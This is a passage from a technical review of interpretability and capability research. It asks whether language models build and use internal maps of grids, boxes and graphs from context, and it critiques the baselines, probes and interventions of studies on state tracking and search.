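Changing the map can show whether it affects predictions. Park and colleagues made a first attempt at this in an appendix. They took the hidden state of the last word in the walk and replaced its coordinates on the first two principal components with those of another word. If the model uses these coordinates to track its position, it should continue as though the walk had reached the other word. With the edit, the model gave the other word's neighbours a total probability of 0.55, or 0.65 when the edit covered three components, compared with 0.16 without it.

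Park and colleagues describe this as a partial causal role, which is fair. But the same components also help to tell the sixteen words apart, so the experiment can't distinguish a change of position from a change of word. An edit that moves "apple" to the position of "egg" may make a copying circuit treat the word as "egg" and retrieve whatever followed "egg" earlier.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reproduced the grid, extended it to other layouts, and then tested the effect of removing it. Three directions extracted from ten walks over one fixed layout captured 93.3% of the variation in where the map lay. Removing them from the hidden states reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

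Ransome then combined deleting the map with ablating what he calls copy heads, which the accuracy figures suggest are Arditi's previous-token heads. Ablating the top 32 reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the map as well reduced it to 20%, barely above chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help, though not all of it. The post misreports one of Arditi's findings by stating that ablating induction heads destroyed the grid, when only ablating previous-token heads did.

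The deletion shows that the model uses something in those three directions. But the random directions are a weak control, because three directions chosen at random from 4,096 carry almost no information about the words, and removing them was bound to be harmless. A better control would remove three directions in which the words differ just as strongly but which don't show the grid. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the 20-point drop came from damage to the model's record of the current or previous word, both of which a copying circuit needs.

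Another of Ransome's results favours neighbour mixing. When the same sixteen words moved to new places on the grid, the map appeared in almost unrelated directions. One might expect a general-purpose internal map to reuse the same directions, but a map made by mixing has to change because each word now mixes with different neighbours.

### A grid and a ring in one context

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contexts made of 100-token stretches of walk, some on the four-by-four grid and others on a ring of sixteen words. In one version the grid and the ring used the same words, so each word had two sets of neighbours. They report that when a context contained equal shares of both, the hidden states encoded the grid and the ring at once, in separate sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that a copying circuit would have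 produced a single blend.

That is not certain. The right angle is not evidence, because principal components are always at right angles to each other. Mixing could also produce both maps. A pattern that changes gradually across the grid will usually change abruptly around the ring, and vice versa, so averaging over both sets of neighbours might strengthen a separate pattern for each. Applying Arditi's one-step model to the combined walks would be an easy check, but the paper doesn't include it.

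The paper's energy figures don't support its account either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues divide the energy by the overall spread of the hidden states, so a lower value still means that neighbouring words are closer together. On the ring alone, they report a change from 0.785 at short contexts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, and conclude that the geometry and the model's accuracy develop together. By their definition, this increase would mean that neighbours moved slightly apart, but it is smaller than the stated uncertainty, so the safest reading is that the energy did not measurably change. Random hidden states would score about 1.07 on this ring, and a perfect circle about 0.08. A plot of two directions may still show a ring while the energy, which covers all directions, stays high.

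They also fitted curves to the model's accuracy and found that it needed more context to adopt the grid than the ring. They attribute this to a bias against complicated structures, since listing the grid's edges takes 96 bits and the ring's 64. But a model that only copied pairs from its context would also have more pairs to learn for the grid, which has 24 edges, than for the ring, which has 16.

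Their interventions are more informative. They prepared 200 pairs of contexts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended in the same word. They then ran the model on the ring context and replaced the final token's hidden state at one layer with the corresponding state from the grid context, a technique known as patching. They scored the effect by comparing the model's preference for the word's grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, where 0 means that patching had no effect and 1 means that the model behaved as it did in the grid context. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. Only one layer runs after layer 30, so the hidden state there is already close to determining the prediction, and swapping it should change the prediction whatever mechanism produced it.

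Kowalyshyn and colleagues give more weight to their results for grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring context. Patching at layer 26 or later made the model favour these neighbours too, which they take as evidence against simple replay of copied pairs. But the pairs were absent only from the ring context. The patched hidden state came from the grid context, which could contain the same pairs many times, so a copying circuit could have written them into that state. A test of inference would have to leave the pairs out of both contexts.

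In a second intervention, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's hidden states in 1,000 grid contexts and 1,000 ring contexts. They then multiplied this vector by five and added it to the hidden states in new ring contexts, a method called steering. This moved the model 44.9% of the way towards the grid preference. A random vector of the same size moved it 1.9% of the way, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels moved it 0.6% in the opposite direction.

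A single direction carries information about which kind of walk the model is reading, which affects the model's predictions. This is the paper's best evidence for something beyond recall of individual pairs, but the direction need not be a map. A walk on the grid visits the central words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on the ring visits every word equally often. If the words kept their places from one context to the next, the direction could partly encode how common each word was. Steering was also much less effective for specific neighbours that the ring context had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference of structure operate in parallel. Their results fit that conclusion but don't rule out copying alone.

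### Word pairs missing from the walk

A model can predict the next word without a map, using only a list of which words have followed which. For the sixteen-word grid, this list has only 48 entries, two for each edge. A better test is to leave some pairs of neighbours out of the context entirely and check whether the model still expects one to follow the other.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Each place on a hidden four-by-four grid had four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods, and each visit during the walk was recorded as one of the four, chosen at random. The researchers left certain pairs of words from adjoining places out of the 2,048-token context, so a model could not predict those pairs by copying them. For these missing pairs, Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight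 model from Google, still rated words from adjoining places above the rest, though less clearly than for pairs it had seen.

A looser kind of copying might explain the result. If the walk often goes from a particular animal to a particular food, a circuit that matches words by meaning could predict other foods after other animals. The model would then have a list of which categories follow which, but no map of the grid. Hosseini and colleagues ran no interventions that could distinguish such a list from a map.

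They draw a similar conclusion from a six-by-six grid with one word per place, where showing the test walk once earlier in the context made almost no difference. But each move between neighbours would occur about eight times in 1,024 tokens anyway, so one more example would hardly help a model that only copied earlier moves.

Using four unrelated words at each place would make copying by meaning much harder. Asking for a word two steps away on the grid would rule out copying the answer from any single pair.

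## Whether an encoded map gets used

A map that helps a model continue a walk may be useless for any other question about the same places. Lepori and colleagues tested this with a task they call adaptive world modelling. A model reads a walk over a hidden grid of words, then some word pairs that all follow one unstated rule, such as "two steps down". It must apply the rule to a new word.

### From pear to cucumber

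Matsutani and colleagues adopted the task and used fruit for the words. In one of their prompts, the walk is 48 words long and ends with "peach, citrus, lime, berry". Six pairs follow: peach–apple, lemon–cherry, citrus–strawberry, lime–fig, berry–banana and prune–tomato. The question is which fruit goes with pear. The model sees no picture, but the walk and the pairs fit this layout:

```
peach    citrus    apple       strawberry
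lemon    lime      cherry      fig
pear     berry     cucumber    banana
prune    plum      tomato      ?
```

The question mark stands for a sixteenth word that the walk never reached. The rule is "two steps to the right", so the answer is cucumber. The pairs have to convey the rule because a list of words doesn't define "right", and the same walk would fit a grid turned on its side.

The model can't get this answer by copying. The walk never goes from pear to cucumber, and the only neighbour it shows for pear is lemon, so the model can't join pear–berry to berry–cucumber either. It has to infer where pear belongs. It could do this from the fact that pear adjoins lemon, so pear's partner should adjoin lemon's partner, cherry. The walk shows four neighbours of cherry, and lime, fig and apple already appear in the pairs, which leaves cucumber.

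### Answering at once and answering later

Before testing hidden rules, Lepori and colleagues gave four open-weight models the easier task of naming any valid next word in a walk. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the "prefilled" version, the walk was in the model's own half-written reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the "instruction" version, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to start a reply before giving the next word, with only a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer.

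The models reliably gave a valid word in the prefilled version but struggled to do so in the instruction version. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both, or perhaps slightly better in the instruction version. Walks of 1,500 tokens didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to use these maps.

Another possible explanation is that the models copy using an induction circuit, which works from the current token. In the prefilled version, that token is the last word of the walk, so the circuit can start immediately. In the instruction version, the current token is a piece of formatting, so the model must first retrieve the last word. If the models continue walks by copying, they were not using a map in the prefilled version either.

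The idea for the comparison came from Hu and Frank (2024), *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Developmental psychologists use "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a child not understanding the question. Hu and Frank found that language models also did worse when a test added such demands, and that the performance of smaller models dropped more. The instruction version may have added such a demand. Consistent with this, most of the larger commercial models that Lepori and colleagues tried did reasonably well on it.

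### What guessing would score

On the hidden-rule task with a 4-by-4 grid, the open-weight models were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. Lepori and colleagues tested 1,000 arrangements of words in each condition and also used a 5-by-5 grid and lines of 16 and 25 words.

For one-step rules, they calculated that picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 53.3% on the shorter line, 52.1% on the longer one, and 33.3% and 31.2% on the grids. A guesser without a map could do better by also skipping any neighbour that was the answer in an earlier pair. With ten of the twelve possible pairs in the prompt, it would score about 59% on the 4-by-4 grid, so 40% is a poor result.

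The two-step rule needs a different baseline. Only eight pairs of words are two steps apart in the right direction on a 4-by-4 grid, so the prompt contained six of them. No word appears in two pairs, because the rule always leads from one half of the grid to the other. The arithmetic of elimination is then:

```
words in six pairs:          6 × 2  = 12
plus the word in question:   12 + 1 = 13
words left over:            16 − 13 =  3
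```

One of the three is the answer, so a model that guesses among them will be right a third of the time. In the fruit example, the three are cucumber, plum and the sixteenth word. A model that considers only fruit it has seen in that walk has two to choose from. Matsutani and colleagues identified this shortcut in their own version of the task, but it applies equally to the earlier one. A score of 40% is weak evidence of a usable map, because guessing among the three would score 33%.

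Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed to work out the rule. They kept the pairs but stated the position of every word outright. Accuracy rose substantially, with some models passing 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the models could often infer a rule from pairs when the map was written out. The hidden states were consistent with this, since words in the pairs reflected the layout less faithfully than the same words in the walk.

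### Two steps are harder than one

Besides supplying a map, stating the coordinates turns "two steps down" into adding two to a number, so the model no longer has to follow one connection and then another. Models that answer without written reasoning are bad at following connections in sequence, even when the prompt lists them all. *ImplicitHop* (2026) gave fifteen models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. With reasoning switched off, they could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9–40% of the time.

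*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with up to 8 billion parameters, after general-purpose training on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then three more facts of the form "born in the same year as". None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. Part of the failure on two-step rules therefore comes from a general difficulty with combining facts, but this difficulty can't explain the poor scores on one-step rules.

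Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, offer a reason why models may fail to use what they have worked out. Information in a language model moves only upwards through the layers, so if the model works something out at layer 20 while reading one word, the lower layers can't use it when they process later words. In their example, a man takes a fishing pole to "the bank". The upper layers interpret this as a river bank, but when a later question mentions a cash machine, the lower layers start again from the ambiguous word, and the model may answer as if he had gone to a financial bank.

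A map that forms in late layers would have the same problem, since few layers remain after it to look up a position and apply a rule. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model processes what it has written starting from the first layer. Lepori and colleagues also suggest making such information available to earlier layers, though they didn't test this.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on lines and grids

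Reasoning models can write out a map before answering. Lepori and colleagues tested four from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

Lines are easier than grids because two steps along a line, without turning back, can end at no more than two words. From the middle of a 5-by-5 grid, two such steps can end at eight words, four in a straight line from the start and four diagonal to it. To distinguish these two groups using a walk, a model has to detect that the starting word shares two neighbours with each diagonal word but only one with each word in a straight line.

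When the prompt stated the map explicitly, both Gemini models got the maximum score, so they had no trouble inferring the rule. They were less reliable at working out the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, and the grader accepted any such mention without checking where they placed the words on it. Telling the models the grid's size and that the pairs linked positions on it raised their scores, but not to 100%.

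Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 tokens of written reasoning, but Flash sometimes did much better with none. Since nobody outside the companies can read these models' hidden states, the experiment can't show whether the models never formed a map or formed one and didn't use it.

### Solved problems from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues changed the prompt by placing up to 32 complete demonstrations before the final problem, each with its own walk, pairs, question and correct answer. Every demonstration used a different arrangement of fruit, which they call a "world", so its answers didn't show where anything was in the final problem. They also left out questions whose answer appeared exactly two places from the query word in the walk, because a model could have copied it.

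Accuracy rose on all five layouts tested, for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. It rose even when the demonstrations used grids of a different shape. By contrast, Lepori and colleagues had seen little benefit from repeating the task within a prompt, but they had shown only three rounds, with three pairs in each and every word in the same place throughout.

Newer commercial models gained more. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 demonstrations, even though it had no room to write out a map. The researchers had turned off its reasoning, asked for a single fruit with no explanation and capped the reply at 16 tokens.

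The demonstrations didn't improve the map itself. To measure the map's quality, the researchers trained a probe to tell which fruits are adjacent, and scored it by how often it ranked an adjacent pair above a non-adjacent one. Guessing would score 0.5. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe scored 0.78 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with sixteen, so the map was usable but rough in both cases.

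Adding demonstrations changed where the model encoded the map and what it attended to. A probe trained on hidden states from prompts without demonstrations scored only 0.71 on those from prompts with sixteen. The representations of the fruits in the pairs reflected the layout more closely, whereas in the earlier study they had reflected it poorly. Just before answering, the model also attended more to the walk relative to the pairs.

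Matsutani and colleagues add that the average shift in the hidden states was nearly at right angles to the map. This isn't informative by itself, because a random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions usually lies about 88 degrees from any given plane.

### Shuffling the walk

Demonstrations might also teach a model that the answer is always a fruit the pairs haven't used, which would let it answer by elimination. To test this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which removed the information about which fruits are adjacent but left the pairs intact. The Qwen3 models scored almost as well as before, so most of their improvement didn't depend on the layout of the final grid.

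The commercial models did clearly better with the real walk than with the shuffled one. Elimination alone can't raise a model's accuracy far above 33% on the 4-by-4 grid, or 50% where the walk has missed one of the leftover fruits. Matsutani and colleagues also separately examined the cases where a model picked one of the three leftover fruits. With demonstrations, models chose the right one more than a third of the time, by a modest margin for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and by a large margin for the commercial models.

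Those models must have used the order of the walk, but they could have done so without building a whole map. The reasoning from pear to cucumber used the neighbours of two words and some elimination, without working out where plum or banana was.

Scores fell substantially when the demonstrations contained only walks, only pairs, or pairs with random answers. This suggests that models gained from seeing walks and correct pairs together, even though elimination needs only the pairs.

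The same caution applies to the practical tasks in the study. Demonstrations from other worlds also helped models play Othello, choose actions on unfamiliar websites, and solve ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the fixed puzzles that preceded the interactive ARC-AGI-3. In Othello, a move to a random square is legal 15.9% of the time, and a move to a random empty square is legal 41.4% of the time. A model could improve from the first rate to the second just by learning from the demonstrations to avoid squares already played, without tracking which player holds each square.

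### Erasing the map

The most direct evidence that demonstrations increase the use of the map comes from the experiment in which Matsutani and colleagues erased it at every layer throughout the final walk. For comparison, they made an equally large edit in random directions at right angles to the map. They measured how much each edit reduced the log-probability of the right answer. A reduction of 0.1 makes the answer about 10% less likely, for instance lowering its probability from 50% to 45%.

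The table shows the damage for five of the fifteen combinations of model and grid, first without demonstrations and then with sixteen. The last column gives how much the damage from erasing the map grew relative to the damage from the random edit.

| Model and grid | Map erased | Random edit | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 × 4 | 0.117 → 0.106 | 0.221 → 0.052 | +0.158 |
| Qwen3-4B, 5 × 5 | 0.088 → 0.114 | 0.207 → 0.059 | +0.174 |
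| Qwen3-8B, 4 × 4 | 0.129 → 0.050 | 0.124 → 0.023 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 × 4 | 0.023 → 0.026 | 0.102 → 0.039 | +0.066 |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 × 5 | −0.022 → 0.083 | 0.069 → 0.018 | +0.156 |

The gap moved in the predicted direction in all fifteen combinations, and the change was statistically significant in twelve. Matsutani and colleagues take this as causal evidence that demonstrations make models rely more on the map.

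In the separate columns, the random edit did less damage with demonstrations in every combination, but erasing the map did more damage in eight and less in seven. The extra damage from erasing the map accounted for more than half of the change only for Qwen3-14B on the 3-by-5 grid. It accounted for none of the change for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid.

The method can reasonably be defended if the random edit is a fair measure of general robustness. If demonstrations make a model more robust in general, every edit should do less harm, so a map edit that stays equally harmful would suggest that the model relies more on the map. But there is reason to doubt that the random edit is a fair measure. Erasing the map moves each word's hidden state towards the average for all the words. The random edit takes whatever the hidden state contains in some arbitrary directions, rescales it to match the size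 of the map edit, and subtracts it. If those directions originally held very little, the edit subtracts far more than was there and pushes the hidden state somewhere unusual. That would explain why, without demonstrations, the random edit did more damage than erasing the map in fourteen of the fifteen combinations. The shrinking damage from the random edit could then mean that longer prompts make models more tolerant of noise.

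The small effect of erasing the map doesn't show that the models ignored it either, because much of the map survived. After twenty rounds of erasure, a new probe still scored 0.68 in the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, down from 0.76. If moving pear to another place on the map changed the answer to match, that would be much stronger evidence that the models use the map than a general loss of accuracy.

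### The prompt's share of the failure

A map is "inert" only relative to a particular prompt, and for the strongest models the prompt seems to have been a large part of the problem. Given examples of what to do with a walk, GPT-6.1-Terra went far beyond elimination with no written reasoning and no change to its weights. Its failures on shorter prompts are therefore weak evidence of what it can do with this kind of information.

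For the small open-weight models, the original finding has held up better. Demonstrations raised their scores, but the shuffled walks show that most of the gain came from elimination, and the evidence that the models used their maps more is weak. Demonstrations may also help little in other tasks. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested whether eight models could classify geometric constraints. Probes on their hidden states scored about 0.7 out of 1, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Four solved examples raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, only from 0.09 to 0.14.

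Some open-weight models can use new information in simpler cases. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of eleven models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the sufficiently large ones reliably inferred unstated relationships between unfamiliar entities. Each prompt stated just two relationships among three entities, such as who was older than whom. Reading these is much easier than extracting sixteen positions from a walk.

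Whether a model uses a representation probably also depends on how familiar the material is. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to name everyday things from descriptions, such as "bee" for a small, buzzing insect. They swapped in the wrong description, then restored only the part of the hidden states that encoded concepts. At the best layer, this recovered 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word. The model clearly used that representation, but it had learned about bees in training and only had to apply that knowledge to a new task, whereas it has to learn the layout of a grid of fruit entirely from the context.

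No experiment here intervenes on the map in a model that clearly succeeds on such a grid. Researchers can inspect the Qwen3 models, but most of those models' gains come from elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra does much better, but outside researchers can't edit its hidden states.

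## Tracking changes and finding paths

To plan, a model that knows the layout of an environment must still track state, which means working out which state a series of actions leads to, and search for a series of actions that reaches the goal. It can fail at either task even when the prompt contains every fact it needs.

### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested state tracking with a task that later studies adopted. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists up to twelve changes, and asks what one box now contains. A shortened version with three boxes looks like this:

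| Change | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The model sees only the starting contents and the changes, so it has to work out the rest of the table, or at least the part the question concerns.

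Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task after finding a flaw in an earlier study, in which a probe had seemed to read the contents of beakers from hidden states with about 75% accuracy. In 87.6% of those cases, the beaker either had not changed or had been emptied. On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. The boxes task therefore has no instruction to empty a box, and its objects, such as books and rocks, could be in any box.

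GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's starting contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven changes to the same box, GPT-3.5 was still right more than 25% of the time. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on computer code explained its better results, because writing code requires keeping track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported this idea with tests on the Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek families.

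*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes that code training is necessary for entity tracking. Its tests use natural stories instead of numbered boxes, and much smaller models did well on them, while human readers were far from perfect. Stories may be easier partly because they make some outcomes more likely than others, a clue the boxes task was meant to remove. A low score on the boxes task doesn't prove that a model can't follow changes in ordinary prose.

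### Waiting for the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models do something close to waiting for a question about Box 1 and then looking back for everything that mentioned it, rather than updating a table of all the boxes after every change.

They trained probes on the hidden state of the last token before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the prompt, these were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and their accuracy approached 90%, against 50% for guessing. A model could in principle store the contents of different boxes at different tokens, but probes on the text of each change didn't find updated contents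 there either.

The model handles "remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the jar as something not to mention, without effectively tying that mark to Box 2. This always works in the original task because no object appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
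|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, the prompt removes "the hat" from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, the prompt removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the second, the model is plainly wrong, and the error could matter to an agent tracking identical parts in several warehouses. Erasing the mark from the hidden states brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in these two situations, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. The larger model almost never failed the third test, so it must be able to account for the order of changes to some extent.

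Models seem to treat relationships between people in a similar way. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* reports that models mostly store each stated relationship as a separate link and combine the links when a question requires it. In one experiment, a prompt stated that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. The researchers replaced the hidden states for "Beth" with those for "Eve", taken from the same position in a prompt about another family. The model then answered as though Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. An edit like this can show that a model uses a map, although this map has only two links.

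A model that waits for a question before looking anything up saves work when there is only one question. Planning involves many, because the model has to check whether each possible action is allowed and what it would change. Looking everything up again for each check gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Combining moves in pairs

Networks can learn a more systematic method with enough training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a row of objects through a series of shuffles. Each shuffle lists the objects' new positions. The shuffle 42315 moves the first object to position 4, leaves the second in position 2, and so on, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. The shuffle 12534 then turns DBCAE into DBAEC.

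The obvious method is to apply one shuffle after another, using at least one layer for each. Li and colleagues found no sign of it. Their models instead combined neighbouring shuffles:

1. After the first round, each hidden state holds the combined effect of the latest two shuffles.
2. After the second round, it holds the combined effect of the latest four.
3. After the third round, it holds the combined effect of the latest eight, and so on.

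At this rate, a hundred shuffles take seven rounds. The results from probes and patching both fit this account, since the length of the series for which the model had computed the order grew exponentially with layer depth.

Some of the models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then used something like the pairwise method to choose among the rest. These models generally did worse than the others on long series. Both these models and the others dropped steeply in accuracy at some point beyond the lengths seen in training.

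These models trained on 900,000 series of 100 shuffles and were given the correct order after every step. Their results therefore show what a network's layers can do after practice in one environment, but not what a language model does with a new environment in its prompt. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary models don't develop anything similar for the boxes because the text names every object that moves, which means looking things up is usually enough.

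The pairwise method also needs a short summary of what a series of actions does. Two shuffles in a row amount to another shuffle, so the summary never gets longer. In the six rooms, a summary could list where a series of moves ends from each starting room. For a game like chess, the same kind of list would have to cover a vast number of positions.

### Why layers run out

A language model with 80 layers applies the same 80 layers to every token, however hard the problem is. As Mozer and colleagues point out, information can't move back down the layers, so when each state depends on the one before it, the model has to compute each new state at a higher layer than the last, and eventually runs out of layers.

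Under some technical assumptions, a network with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which covers circuits of fixed depth. Following shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) cites the resulting theorem by Merrill and colleagues that no language model with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long series of such shuffles unless the two classes are equal, which most theorists doubt. However, a fixed number of layers is enough to follow shuffles of three objects.

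Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a model can overcome this limit if its number of layers grows with just the logarithm of the input length. This holds both for tracking a fixed set of states and for checking whether two points in a network are connected. The model can combine moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so doubling the number of moves adds only one round. A million moves would take about 20 rounds, which is well within the depth of a large model. But as Mozer and colleagues note, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

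Written steps remove the limit, because the model processes its own text from the first layer again. The more it writes, the more computations it can do in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can imitate any computer program this way, given enough written steps. Tang and colleagues found that some of the information about what is in which box fades as more changes follow, so a written summary also helps by giving the model something recent to read.

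A model can still ignore what it wrote. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". The fast version replied that the number was below 41 and then that it was above 70. The reasoning version chose 42 in its written thoughts, but when the user guessed 42, it replied "lower".

Engineers could instead build networks that send information from the top layers back to the bottom as they read. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, a small network of this type tracked five objects through 256 swaps, eight times as many as in any training example, and got the final order right 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. A version that sent information back only once every four tokens was right only about 20% of the time after 64 swaps.

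### One mistake in a hundred

Small error rates add up over a long series of steps. If a model updates the state correctly with probability p at each step, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

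An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is small for a single step, but over 100 steps it makes the difference between usually failing and usually succeeding. By the same arithmetic, the old GPT-3.5 result of 25% success after seven changes corresponds to about 82% per change.

In practice, mistakes are often not independent. A model that loses track of identical objects will do so every time they come up, so it may be reliable in one environment and very unreliable in another, whatever its average accuracy. Mistakes can also be harmless, such as one about a box that nobody asks about. Many agents can correct mistakes about their location as they go, because software reports the current room after each move. The calculation therefore matters most for plans that a model has to make entirely in advance.

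### Money in room 6

One of the first systematic studies of planning from a description focused mainly on search. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted experiments on human navigation to test eight language models. In the simplest environment, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which holds $10, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which holds $50. The model has to decide which room to enter from the lobby.

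The researchers then changed the environment. In one version, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, so the better choice becomes room 1. In another, the prize in room 5 rises to $100. They also added shortcuts and detours, and repeated the tests with larger layouts and with people or objects in place of rooms. The six layouts included a tree with seven rooms, a 12-room version of the two corridors, and several with tightly connected clusters.

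GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It had three typical ways of failing:

- It used connections that didn't exist, which happened in over 20% of its four-step plans.
- It took a longer route than necessary, sometimes even to a room next door.
- It went round in circles.

The models could list the connections correctly when asked. But on one task that required finding the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts at its most predictable setting and succeeded in no more than 10% of attempts at any other setting.

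The models did worse on the seven-room tree than on the 12-room corridors, so size wasn't the main difficulty. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of the corridors spelled out whole routes, which the models could reuse with one change. In the clustered layouts, the prompt gave only single connections, so the model had to put a route together. This explanation fits the errors well, but some of the prompts were also confusing. In one detour task, a room that lets the traveller teleport anywhere appears just before a door turns out to be blocked, and the prompt doesn't specify which door. Nobody tested people on the same prompts, so it's hard to know how much the wording mattered.

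GPT-4 wasn't trained to reason at length before answering, so these scores don't show how well current models plan. The study's list of errors is still useful. One error is going in circles, which one would expect from a planner that picks plausible next steps without recording where it has been.

### How a small network searches

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn to search inside its layers, without writing out any steps. They trained small networks from scratch on lists of one-way connections in random order, such as 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3. Given a start of 8 and a goal of 6, the network had to name the next point on the path. The answer is 3, because 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads only to 1.

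By tracing which attention operations affected the answer, they worked out the method. For every point at once, the network keeps a list of the points it can reach from there. At each layer, it extends a point's list by adding the list of a point already on it. Suppose nine rooms stand in a row, each leading to the next:

| After layer | Room 1's list runs to | Newly added list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | room 2 | (the stated connection) |
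| 2 | room 3 | room 2's |
| 3 | room 5 | room 3's |
| 4 | room 9 | room 5's |

Every other room's list grows at the same time, so room 5's list is already long by the time it is used for room 1. The distance covered can double at each layer, as it does when a network combines shuffles in pairs. Once the lists are long enough, the right move is to whichever neighbour of the start has the goal on its list. The researchers found that their best-trained network used this method for more than nine in ten of its answers, while a network with random weights used it for almost none.

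How well a model found paths depended on the distances in its training examples. In ordinary random networks of points, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on those did badly when the goal was further. A model trained on an even mix of distances did almost perfectly up to 20 steps. A model trained on distances up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more, because it had not learned to extend its lists as far as possible at each layer.

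With the size of the network fixed, the share of training runs in which it learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs approached 50 points. Saparov and colleagues then kept the graphs at 31 points and increased the network from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters, which made no consistent difference to how much training it needed. When the network could write down its search one step at a time, it needed only a few layers, but it still struggled to learn from larger graphs.

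Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training alone is unlikely to make larger models robust at search. Their evidence for this is limited because they tested networks thousands of times smaller than today's language models, and they acknowledge that the ability might appear at much greater scale. They show more convincingly that a model with enough layers to search may still not learn how.

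### Stars and the first step

A star-shaped graph shows how training can go wrong. Several branches of equal length lead out from a start point, and the goal is at the end of one of them:

```
S → A → B → C
S → D → E → F
```

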